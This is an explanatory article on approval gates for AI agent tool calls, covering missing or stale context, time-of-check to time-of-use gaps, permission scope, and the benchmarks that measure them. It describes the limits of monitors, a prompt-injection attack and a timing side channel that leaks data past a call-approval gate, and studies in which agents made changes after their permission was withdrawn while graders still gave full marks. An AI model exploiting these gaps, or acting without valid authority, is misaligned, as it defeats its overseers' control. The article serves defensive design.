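# Approving AI agent actions before the relevant context is known

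## What an approval decides and what the approver can see

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that read files, query databases, run commands or send messages. The model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name and arguments. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that this loop can repeat hundreds of times in one session, with all the privileges of the user who started it.

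Some of those calls delete records, spend money or send messages that can't be unsent. Many systems therefore have an approval gate, which holds a call before it runs until an approver allows or denies it. The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or a second model.

### One call from proposal to effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database, then proposes a call to the email tool that would send a message with the subject "Customer Data" to an address at a partner company. This example is adapted from Errico (2026), *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for software that checks agent actions before they run.

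*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the agent stores the complete tool call with a risk assessment, sends the approver a request and suspends that strand of the agent's work. The agent may work on other tasks in the meantime. If the approver agrees, the software restores and runs the stored call, so the arguments cannot change between approval and execution. If the approver refuses, the agent receives a denial with the reason. A human approver may have little information on which to base the decision. According to TrueFoundry's *Human in the Loop*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, the user sees the tool's name and its arguments.

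Errico distinguishes an execution's output from its effect. The output is what the tool returns to the agent, which here might be the word "sent". The effect is what changes in the world, which here is that customer data is now in an outsider's inbox. The approver has to rule on the effect but can read only the text of the request.

That ruling is a false allow if it lets a harmful action through, and a false block if it stops a harmless one. An approver that denied every action would avoid all false allows but make the agent useless.

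A person, a rule or a model can make this decision. For shell commands, the typed instructions that an operating system executes, Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in the coding agent Codex CLI and 75 in Gemini CLI; Cursor shipped with none. In *ToolFence* (2026), the approver is a model that receives one proposed call at a time and returns allow or deny. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) reserve the word "approval" for explicit confirmation by a user or a designated reviewer. Their definition is closer to ordinary usage, but a rule or a model in the same position makes the same decision. They also point out that one valid permission settles little. For example, permission to read a document does not give an agent the authority to send it to someone.

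### Four things the approver may not know

The right verdict often depends on facts outside the text of the call. Those facts are the call's context, and four kinds matter here.

An approver may not be able to see whether facts checked earlier still hold. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an agent that helps a woman named Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft and records that it is ready, and then Oma edits a required field. The agent's context still lists the form as ready, although the check covered only the earlier version.

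The approver may also not know who is asking. When an office shares one assistant, a call to open the salary file looks the same whether it was requested by the payroll clerk, who is allowed to see the file, or by a curious colleague, who is not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is no longer enough to ask which credential a call uses, and that one must also ask whose authority the call exercises and for what task. Conventional software ties authorization to a logged-in user or a particular transaction, but with an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and helper agents can all come between the person and the call.

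The context missing from the sales email is what happened before it. The agent is allowed to query customer records and to send email, but if it queries the records and then emails someone outside the company, it is probably leaking data. Neither call shows this on its own. Earlier events can also show that a harmful-looking action is legitimate. Errico gives the example of an agent that tries to delete database records after its user has asked it to "clean up my test data".

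The approver may also be unable to see what an action will do. Zhong and colleagues note that whoever approves `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine package installation, authorises whatever code the script contains. In their other example, a build command pulls in a malicious component that silently reads the user's login key.

### Absent, stale, withheld and ignored

How to supply a missing fact depends on why the approver lacks it, and there are four distinct reasons.

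An approver may lack context because nobody has it yet. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when a user grants it authority, because the agent discovers which files or services it needs only as results come in. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) states formally that two runs with the same plan, intent and role can meet different states of the world, and that a check at planning time cannot distinguish them. Redesigning the planning check cannot fix this, because the relevant facts don't exist yet when it runs. The remedy is to decide later, though waiting has its own drawbacks, or to add another check once the facts exist.

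Alglave and Cousot define evidence as missing if the record never contained it, and as stale if the record contains it but a later event has invalidated it and nothing current replaces it. Zhou and Zhang's example of staleness is a queued message whose recipient's contact details change before it is sent. Staleness is arguably worse than missing evidence, since an approver might notice that a fact is missing, but an outdated fact looks just like a current one. Handling staleness requires a fresh check at the moment of use, or an approval that lapses when the facts it relied on change.

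Sometimes the system has the relevant fact, but its design keeps the approver from seeing it. The *ToolFence* judge ordinarily gets the user's authenticated request, the proposed call and labels that show where each argument came from. It also gets up to twelve recent successful calls, but only in an optional mode. Withheld context is in principle the easiest to supply, because someone can change what the gate passes on. Designers may have reasons to withhold it, though. A web page the agent has read can contain planted instructions, and a model approver that reads the page is exposed to them too.

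Approvers may not read the context they are shown. In a thought experiment, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two gates for the same coding agent, one that sends its human reviewer five requests a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and clicking by habit, and so approves a malicious one. Older research on permission screens and warnings is consistent with this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that few users attend to the permissions an app requests at installation, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which repeated warnings drew less and less attention. Sending fewer requests would help, but adding information can make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that extra transparency does not always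 make oversight easier, and suggests that tools show important actions and unexpected behaviour.

Real cases mix these conditions. When the prompt for `python3 setup.py` appears, the script is already on the disk and the gate could display its contents, so they are withheld context. Anything the script downloads after it starts is absent context. If the gate displayed four hundred lines of code, most users would ignore them.

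Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and traced 105 of them partly to the user's review of actions. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not reveal the action's effect (some reports involved both). Public complaints are a skewed sample, so the counts are a poor guide to how often these problems occur in general. Still, many of these cases would probably have happened even with a clearer prompt, because approval was automatic and no one was reading prompts.

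### Requests that look identical

Even an attentive, tireless and arbitrarily intelligent approver is limited in what it can do.

An approver's rule takes what the approver sees and returns a verdict, so it returns the same verdict in any two situations that look the same to the approver. If one of those situations calls for "allow" and the other for "deny", no such rule can be right in both.

Let *A*(*w*) be whether allowing the action is acceptable in situation *w*, and *obs*(*w*) be what the approver observes there. Alglave and Cousot prove that a rule can allow all the acceptable cases and no others if and only if *A* has the same value in any two possible situations with the same *obs*. They also construct the best rule for an approver that tolerates no false allows. It groups situations by what the approver observes, and allows the action in a group only if it is acceptable in every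 situation in that group.

Numbers make the cost visible. Imagine 100 requests that look identical, 4 of them harmful.

| What the approver does | False allows | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Allows every request | 4 | 0 |
| Denies every request | 0 | 96 |
| Tosses a coin for each | 2 on average | 48 on average |
| Looks up the deciding fact first | 0 | 0 |

The zero-tolerance rule denies all 100 requests because they are in one group and 4 of them are harmful. An approver that instead denies each request at random with probability *q* stops, on average, the same share *q* of harmful and harmless requests. If it stops an average of 3 of the 4 harmful requests, it also blocks an average of 72 of the 96 harmless ones.

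A cleverer approver could estimate the 4 percent more accurately and weigh the two errors against each other. If a false allow is more than 24 times as bad as a false block, denying every request is better; below that, allowing every request is better. But the approver would still only be choosing between two blanket policies, and couldn't tell which four requests to block.

High confidence in an action does not make up for a missing fact. In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) imagines a platform whose software proposes to suspend an account. Repeated flags, a resemblance to known abuse and a high model score all favour suspension, and the policy permits it. But a group of users filing coordinated complaints against an innocent person could produce the same signals.

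In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on monitors that watch an agent over many rounds. If everything the monitor sees has the same probability distribution in an attack as in a matched innocent run, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, whatever its capacity. Storing more of the same observations does not change this result. Perfect detection is possible if the monitor also receives evidence from outside that view that separates the two runs.

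To test this situation, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built 24 task templates, each in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket. That fact decides whether a critical action is authorized. They scored monitors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Monitors scored 0.48 to 0.51 on violations that came before the agent had seen the deciding fact, and 0.77 to 0.95 on violations that came after. The chance-level result follows from how the tasks were built, so it is more a confirmation than a discovery. It holds even for monitors that read the agent's internal activations, because activations depend only on the model's weights and the text it has received. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that a gate needs a second channel that fetches the fact before the action runs.

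The extra fact can be useful without settling every case. If a lookup shows that all 4 harmful requests are in a group of 20, the approver can deny those 20 and allow the rest, which wrongly blocks 16 requests instead of 96. But choosing what to look up can also be difficult. Alglave and Cousot show that finding a smallest sufficient set of information sources is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

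### When the text is enough

The argument applies in full only to requests that an approver cannot tell apart. Most real requests differ a little, and a skilled approver may notice a faint clue that a careless one would miss.

There is also a way around the argument that does not require the approver to know more. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) derives a similar impossibility for any rule that admits actions, then gives two ways to avoid it: designing the system so that the dangerous case cannot arise, or admitting only actions that are safe in both of the cases that cannot be told apart. For example, an approver can allow an installer to run on a disposable machine with no keys and no network access without knowing what the script will do.

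Many calls can be decided without context. Alglave and Cousot's condition concerns verdicts, so two situations may differ in any way as long as the same verdict suits both. Errico puts some actions, such as dropping a production database or sending data to a known malicious domain, in a forbidden class that the gate always denies, even when there is a plausible story about an urgent request from the chief executive. Listing the files in a project folder is usually harmless, whoever asks. A fixed rule can decide calls like these from their text, quickly and without tiring anyone. Such a rule is more reliable when it denies a call than when it allows one. A match with a forbidden pattern is reason enough to stop a call, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that the call is safe because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, there are countless ways to delete a file without typing `rm`.

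## When the facts change between the check and the action

In the passport example, Oma's form was ready when the agent checked it, but not when the agent relied on that check. The interval between checking a fact and acting on it is called the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. It is dangerous only if someone or something else can change the fact, and if the check and the use are separate steps, so that a change can come between them. A check therefore stays valid if it concerns a file that nobody can edit, or if the system checks and uses the fact in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic step.

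*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines which changes matter for agents that operate a web browser. It compares the page the agent saw with the page as it is when the agent's click arrives. The click refers to something in each version, such as the button at a certain position or the price beside it. The same click has a different meaning if what it refers to has changed, but not if only an advertisement at the bottom of the page has changed.

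### A file name is not a file

The textbook case comes from Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux. Some Unix programs run with an administrator's rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Before such a program opens a file the user has named, it should check that the user could have opened the file without its help. Unix provides separate system calls (requests from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system) for these two steps. The `access call` checks the user's permission, and the `open` call opens the file.

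A program that calls `access` to check a file and then `open` to open it passes the file's name both times, and the kernel looks up the name again on each call. If the user makes the name point to a different file between the two calls, the program checks one file and opens another. Debian's *access(2)* manual page warns that using `access` this way "creates a security hole".

One fix is to open the file first and check it afterwards. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that keeps referring to that file whatever later happens to its name. The program can then check the open file's owner and permissions, and close it without reading it if the user isn't allowed access. Another fix is for the program to temporarily give up its special rights and open the file as the user, so that the kernel checks permission and opens the file in one operation.

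A descriptor fixes which file the program is using, but anyone with permission to write to that file can still change its contents after the check. Coding agents have mishandled both kinds of change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects security advisories for agent products, and in five of them an approval remained in effect after the facts behind it had changed. One product ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In another case, the user had approved a working directory, but the link that led to it later pointed elsewhere. The vendors have fixed all five.

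### Monitors outside the kernel

Approval gates for agents resemble an older tool, the system-call monitor, which watches a program from outside and decides whether to allow its requests to the kernel. A Linux feature called seccomp user notification seems designed for this purpose. When the watched program makes one of the selected calls, the kernel suspends the call and notifies a second program, the supervisor. The supervisor can read the call's arguments, including a file name stored in the watched program's memory, and then tell the kernel to continue the call.

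Yet according to the Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* page, the feature "must not be used to make security policy decisions". The suspended call contains only the memory address of the file name. Before the supervisor responds, an attacker may be able to change the name stored there, and the kernel will use the new name when the call continues. A supervisor may therefore let a call through only if the kernel or another mechanism is certain to block an unsafe version.

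This is why Linux runs its own security checks inside the kernel. The kernel copies the arguments into memory that the program cannot access, works out which file the name refers to, and only then runs the checks, on the same copy and file that it is about to use. A supervisor can do something similar by reading the file name once, opening the file itself, and passing the watched program a descriptor, so the program never supplies the name a second time.

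An agent gate applies the same fix when it stores the complete call and later runs the stored copy, as in *Agent-First Tool API*. This protects the arguments but not what they refer to. If somebody rewrites the script before the stored command `sh ./script.sh` runs, the unchanged command will run the new script.

### Remembered verdicts

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles that security engineers still teach. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They also advised scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, because the system must update remembered results whenever someone's authority changes.

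Any approval given before the action is a remembered verdict in this sense. Unix also uses remembered verdicts. It checks permissions when a program opens a file, then lets the program keep using the file descriptor without checking again, so a user who loses permission can keep reading a file that is already open. Saltzer and Schroeder saw no clean solution. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off immediately may be very disruptive.

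*Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents' work across cloud servers and personal devices. In six test runs, the experimenters revoked an agent's permission while a read was waiting in the queue. Each time, the system finished the read under the old permission but refused to create the write that would have followed. Other designs number each version of the permissions. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, the gate rejects any approval whose number is out of date when the action is about to run.

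Santos-Grueiro examined the approval step in LangChain and the OpenHands development kit, two popular toolkits for building agents, and found that both run an approved call without rechecking the approval policy or the state of the outside world.

### Seconds of thought, hours of waiting

In the Unix case, the check and the use are usually neighbouring lines of a program, a fraction of a second apart. The gap is longer for an agent, which has to run a large model between looking and acting. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed this gap on ten desktop tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The time between the screenshot and the resulting click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. When a call waits for a person's approval, the gap lasts until that person responds, which may take all night.

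Suppose, for example, that the facts behind an approval change at random, once a day on average, and that any change makes the approval stale. The chance that it is stale after *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/24).

| Time between check and action | Chance that the approval is stale |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.006% |
| 1 minute | 0.07% |
| 1 hour | 4% |
| 8 hours | 28% |
| Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 93% |

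The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of one change a day. If the fact is the remaining stock of a popular item and changes once a minute on average, the approval will be stale 8 percent of the time even with a five-second gap.

The formula also assumes that the timing of changes is unrelated to the gap, but an adversary can time a change to fall within it. Someone who controls a web page can change it while the agent is thinking, and someone who can edit a script can wait to do so until a manager has approved it. How rarely the facts change by themselves then no longer matters, because the adversary needs only one change during the gap.

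The adversary's uncertainty about when the gap opens still protects the system. In a simple case worked out by Jiang and colleagues, the gap lasts *w* seconds and is equally likely to open at any moment in a period of *L* seconds. A change made at the best possible time then lands inside the gap with probability *w*/*L*, or with certainty if *w* is at least *L*. Overnight approvals are easy to hit because the gap is long.

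### TOCTOU-Bench

Researchers have only recently begun to measure this problem in agents. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists just two papers on it. In the earlier one, *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark named TOCTOU-Bench.

They started from AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel booking and office work. They removed the tasks about planted instructions, and those with fewer than two tool calls, since a gap needs both a check and a use. That left 66 tasks. For each one, they read the user's request and AgentDojo's reference solution, which is a list of tool calls, and asked whether a later call relies on information from an earlier call being unchanged. By that standard, 56 were vulnerable.

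"Vulnerable" here means that a change between the check and the action could spoil the result. One example is booking a meeting in an hour that was free when the agent read the calendar. The figure is evidence that ordinary office work includes many checks followed by actions, but it doesn't measure how often they go wrong.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three countermeasures on agents that ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. The mildest was prompt rewriting, in which a model rewords the user's request before the agent plans, for instance by adding an instruction to confirm the current state immediately before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suspect that rewording made little difference because the requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools.

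State integrity monitoring is meant to detect a risky sequence as it happens. GPT-4o first uses the tool descriptions to mark every ordered pair of tools that could form a check and a use. A monitor then follows the agent's calls and stops the agent when it is about to complete a marked pair. The monitor detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14 percent of those the agent planned itself. Its marks were based only on the tool descriptions, without the context of the user's request, which the people who labelled the tasks had read.

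Tool fusing had the largest effect. It combines a marked pair of calls into one tool that runs both without going back to the model in between. The test covered only workplace-chat tasks, where the average gap shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But fusing relies on the monitor's marks, so it doesn't help with the many pairs the monitor misses. It also suits only cases where the model doesn't need to process the first result before the second call runs. Unless the service locks the data, another program can still change it during the remaining 0.07 seconds.

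With all three countermeasures in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain how the initial 12 percent fits with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, so the combined result is hard to interpret.

### Checking again at the last moment

Later work has had more success with a second check just before the action. Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source browser agents on 14 cases, nine on pages the researchers had built and five on real websites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. In one case, the user wants to buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is thinking.

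All ten agents acted on outdated prices and expired codes. They clicked the right button, but the facts around it had changed. Seven also clicked on the wrong thing when the layout shifted. These seven aim at a position on the screen, which, like a file name, can later refer to something else. The other three find a button by its identity in the page's code, which works more like a file descriptor, and they withstood the layout changes.

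Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to the page while the model computes its next action. Just before the action, it checks the record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. An agent that had failed all 14 cases failed none of them with this defence, in ten runs of each, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

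A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains because browsers offer no way to check a page and click on it in one step. If thinking takes between 10 and 15 seconds, a well-timed change has a 2.6 percent chance of landing in that gap, by the formula above. In two series of 1,000 trials, which chose the moment of the change differently, the change landed in the gap twice in one series and three times in the other. Although this is rare, an adversary who can keep trying will eventually get through.

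The defence also produces false blocks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can set off the monitor, and many pages refresh their advertisements constantly. All 14 cases involved a change that mattered, so the results don't show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary browsing.

Xu built a similar defence for agents that operate a whole desktop. Just before each click, it compares the area around the target, the full screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. It stopped all 180 attempts to tamper with the desktop, with no false alarms and a delay of under 0.1 seconds. But it missed almost all changes to a web page's code that left the screen looking the same, because it doesn't examine the code.

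When the facts change, software can also update a pending action instead of cancelling it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, first showed how often an agent fails when the task changes before it acts, even if it sees everything it should. They gave an agent the same changing screen images on the same schedule in two conditions. It succeeded 96 percent of the time when the task stayed open until it acted, and 29 percent when the task moved on in the meantime. They then had an agent click on a drifting balloon. It always missed because it aimed at where it had first seen the balloon. When the software kept the decision to click on the balloon but refreshed the position just before clicking, the agent always hit it, although the model was no faster.

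This repair is riskier at an approval gate, because the refreshed call differs from the one the approver saw. The approval presumably still covers a new position for the same balloon, but it may not cover a new price for the same ticket.

### Warning the agent

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would notice stale facts by themselves, using 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In some runs the agent was told nothing about this, in others it received a factual notice, and in others it had a tool to look up the current status. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority.

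| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.)

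The agents could not have discovered some of the changes without a signal, so the first column partly reflects the study's design. But their ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and each of the first four models in the table still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those cases. The stronger models nearly always respected a notice, but most didn't check for one. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception and consulted the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

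An ordinary test of task success would miss this. Santos-Grueiro also withdrew permission just before the first change in three tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. Four of the five models made the forbidden change in every run. The official scorer still gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

### Making the check part of the action

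Notices depend on someone sending them in time, and a second check still leaves at least a short gap before the action. To close the gap completely, the service that carries out the action has to check the facts and act in one atomic step. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that a comparison just before a write to stored data can still miss a change made between the comparison and the write. Zhou and Zhang give the example of two purchasing agents trying to buy the last item in stock. If checking the stock and reserving the item are separate steps, both agents can find one left and both can reserve it.

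Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, measured how far a budget can be overspent when many requests draw on it at once. In their experiment, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When the gate checked the budget as each request arrived and the database made the transfer afterwards, about 80 went through on average, even though each check was correct for the balance it read. When the check and the transfer formed one protected step, exactly 50 went through. The test was scripted and involved no language model, so the excess came from the timing alone.

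Human approval makes this harder because a manager may take hours to answer, which is too long to keep a budget locked. Peng and Wu compare the alternatives in a small test, in which one transfer waits for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one rival for the same budget arrive. Locking everything preserves the approval but delays all 16 unrelated transfers. Releasing the lock and checking again when the manager answers lets the 16 proceed, but the rival transfer uses up the budget first. The gate then avoids a false allow by refusing the transfer the manager has just approved, which wastes the manager's decision.

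Reserving the money when the request enters review works better. The 16 unrelated transfers proceed, the system immediately refuses the rival, and the approved transfer goes through. But when Peng and Wu scaled the test up to 64 teams, 12.4 percent of the unrelated transfers finished during the wait under reservations, compared with 18.0 percent under rechecking. Reservations also suit only things that a system can set aside, such as money, stock or seats. For other facts, such as whether a customer still lives at the same address, the system can stop others from changing them during the wait, or check again at the end.

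An atomic check must also cover every fact on which the approval depends, and different services may hold those facts. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an approval service withdraws permission to install software, but the software stays the same. A check that the software is unchanged passes, and the installation goes ahead without permission. No single step can span two independent services unless they cooperate. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the other service uses it up in the same step as the write. An unused reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws permission after it is issued.

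## What an approval covers and how long it lasts

A reservation like Santos-Grueiro's is about as narrow as an approval gets, because it covers one action, once. Most approvals are broader. An insurance company that lets an agent pay claims, for example, could choose among four scopes of approval.

| What the company approves | What the agent may do | What ends the approval |
|---|---|---|
| A class of actions | Handle claims, with whatever tools that takes | Someone withdraws it |
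| One tool with any arguments | Use the payment tool for any amount and any payee | Someone withdraws it, or the agent uses it up |
| One exact call | Pay $4,800 on one particular claim | The payment itself, or an expiry time |
| One exact call in one exact state | Pay $4,800 on that claim while the damage estimate and the company's rules stay the same | The payment, an expiry time, or a change in any of those facts |

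A standing permission approves a whole class of later actions in advance. It spares the approver from answering the same question repeatedly, but the approver has to guess what those actions will be. Narrower approvals use binding, which ties each approval to a particular caller, action or state and voids it if any of these differs. Narrower approvals require less guesswork, but someone has to give many more of them.

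### Permissions on phones

Mobile phones had this problem years before AI agents did. When users installed an app on Android 5.1 or earlier, they saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as reading text messages or finding the phone's location. They could accept the whole list or do without the app. Each permission then covered every later use, whatever the app was doing at the time.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42 percent didn't know that the permissions existed. Only 3 percent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, 20 percent of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion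 when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. The researchers recruited the survey respondents through advertisements inside apps, so that sample may be unusual, but they recruited the laboratory participants differently and found the same level of attention.

Even an attentive user could not have known at installation when an app would use its permissions. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75 percent of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. For 423 sensitive requests, the researchers later showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing at the time. Participants said they would have blocked 35 percent of these requests, and 30 of the 36 would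 have blocked at least one. One participant objected that the app "wasn't doing anything that needed my current location."

Earlier research had identified 12 permissions as suitable for a prompt at the moment of use, but apps requested these 213 times an hour on each phone, which was too often to ask the user every time.

iPhones used a compromise, which Android adopted in version 6.0. The system asks the first time an app requests a given permission, then applies the answer to all of that app's later requests for the same permission. This is still a standing permission, but the user grants it in the context of one actual request.

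*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of how well a user's first answer predicts their later wishes. The study followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, each participant's phone showed a request that an app had just made and asked whether they would have allowed it. Participants answered 4,224 of these prompts and said they would have denied 60 percent of the requests. The researchers then calculated how often different policies would have matched the answers.

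Of the participants, 53 percent either allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything. The others gave mixed answers, which depended partly on whether the app was visible at the time.

| Policy | All participants | Nearly always the same answer | Mixed answers | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 25.0% | 6.0% | 44.1% | 0 |
| Ask on first use | 84.6% | 93.3% | 64.5% | 12 |
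| Ask on first use, separately for visible and invisible apps | 83.3% | 92.9% | 64.3% | 16 |

(The percentages are medians across people, which is why allowing everything scores 25 percent although participants would have allowed 40 percent of requests overall.)

A first answer therefore works well for people who would give the same answer every time, but it is wrong more than a third of the time for people whose wishes depend on the situation. Asking separately about visible and invisible apps added prompts without matching users' wishes any better, even though visibility affected the answers of people in this second group. Narrowing a permission evidently isn't enough if the new limits reflect only part of what matters to the user. A model trained on each person's earlier answers in similar situations did better, predicting at least 95 percent of decisions correctly.

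The participants' answers had no effect on their phones, so they may have denied requests more readily than they would if a denial could stop an app from working. Wijesekera and colleagues also regard their figure for asking on first use as an upper bound. Android's real prompt often appears when an app requests something harmless, such as a list of the phone's location services, and the answer then also covers the later request for the location itself.

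Android still asks for permission on first use, but that permission no longer has to last indefinitely. Since version 11, released in 2020, users have been able to allow access to the camera, microphone or location "only this time", and the system withdraws sensitive permissions from apps the user hasn't opened for months.

### Allow-rules in Claude Code

Users of coding agents face a similar choice. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before running a shell command, the user can approve that one command or choose "don't ask again". Users can also write a rule that allows all commands of a certain form, or start a session in a bypass mode that skips the prompts.

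Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That month, 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

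Many of the rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5 percent of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43 percent have one that covers interpreters, which are programs that run code in languages such as Python. (It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule.) A rule that allows `python` with any arguments names only one tool, but as with `python3 setup.py`, it covers whatever the code does, so it permits almost anything the user's account can do. How much an approval covers depends on the tool, and allowing any arguments would permit far less for one that looks up the weather.

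Standing permissions are arguably riskier for agents than for phone apps. An app runs prewritten code that usually stays the same until the next update, while an agent composes its commands as it works, and a web page it has just read can influence them. A person who wrote an allow-rule a month earlier could not have foreseen that page.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each call instead of the user. It therefore had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of prompts, although the figures are counts of what users did and don't depend on anyone's judgement. In auto mode, ordinary allow-rules still take effect before a call reaches the classifier, but any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code is suspended. Suspended rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another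 mode.

Users seem to think harder about some broad approvals than about narrow ones. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3 percent of its requests to run particular commands. The comparison is rough, since a user may reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong thing. Still, it suggests that narrowing an approval to a single command doesn't guarantee that users will examine the command.

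### Approving a tool or approving a call

The difference between approving a tool and approving an exact call matters most when someone is trying to misuse the approval. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses this difference mathematically. Prompt injection means planting instructions in an email, web page or other content to get an agent to follow them as if they came from its user.

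In Dongol's example, an agent repeatedly reads an email, gets a reply that its user, Alice, has approved, and sends it. The agent's memory also contains private data unrelated to these replies. An attacker sends an email that says "send the private data", and the model obeys after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent has sent it.

| What happens | Alice's approval covers the tool | Alice's approval covers the exact call |
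|---|---|---|
| Alice approves her reply | The gate will allow the next message, whatever it says | The gate will allow one message with exactly this text |
| The model tries to send the private data | Allowed | Denied |
| The agent tries to send Alice's reply | Denied, because the approval is used up | Allowed |

Under tool approval, Alice answered correctly, but the gate still made both kinds of error. It let the harmful message through, a false allow, and then stopped the one she wanted, a false block. The two gates differ only in what they store, which is a yes or no for the tool gate and the approved text for the call gate.

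Dongol's test of security compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan behind the same gate but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also have learned by sending some email to the reference agent. Tool approval fails this test, while call approval passes it against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages. The computer-checked proof covers every injection that tries to send a message, as long as the model eventually stops obeying injections. The agent eventually sends every approved reply and sends nothing else.

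Call approval fails against an attacker who can also see when messages arrive. If the private data is identical to Alice's reply, the injected call passes the gate and the reply goes out one step early. The attacker can tell from the timing that the two match.

A coincidence like that is unlikely, but an attacker could arrange one. In Dongol's model, an injected instruction can use anything in the agent's memory to compose its message. It could tell the model to send a copy of Alice's reply immediately if the first digit of a door code is odd, and something else if it is even. The gate would allow the copy and deny anything else. The attacker would receive the same text either way, but its timing would reveal whether the digit was odd.

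Dongol's results apply to agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted content. Many coding agents choose each call as they go, so the proof for call approval does not cover them. The attack on tool approval probably works on them too, since it only requires an approval that doesn't specify the arguments. Dongol also assumes that Alice's reply comes from a trusted source and remains the right thing to send.

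### A signed pass for one action

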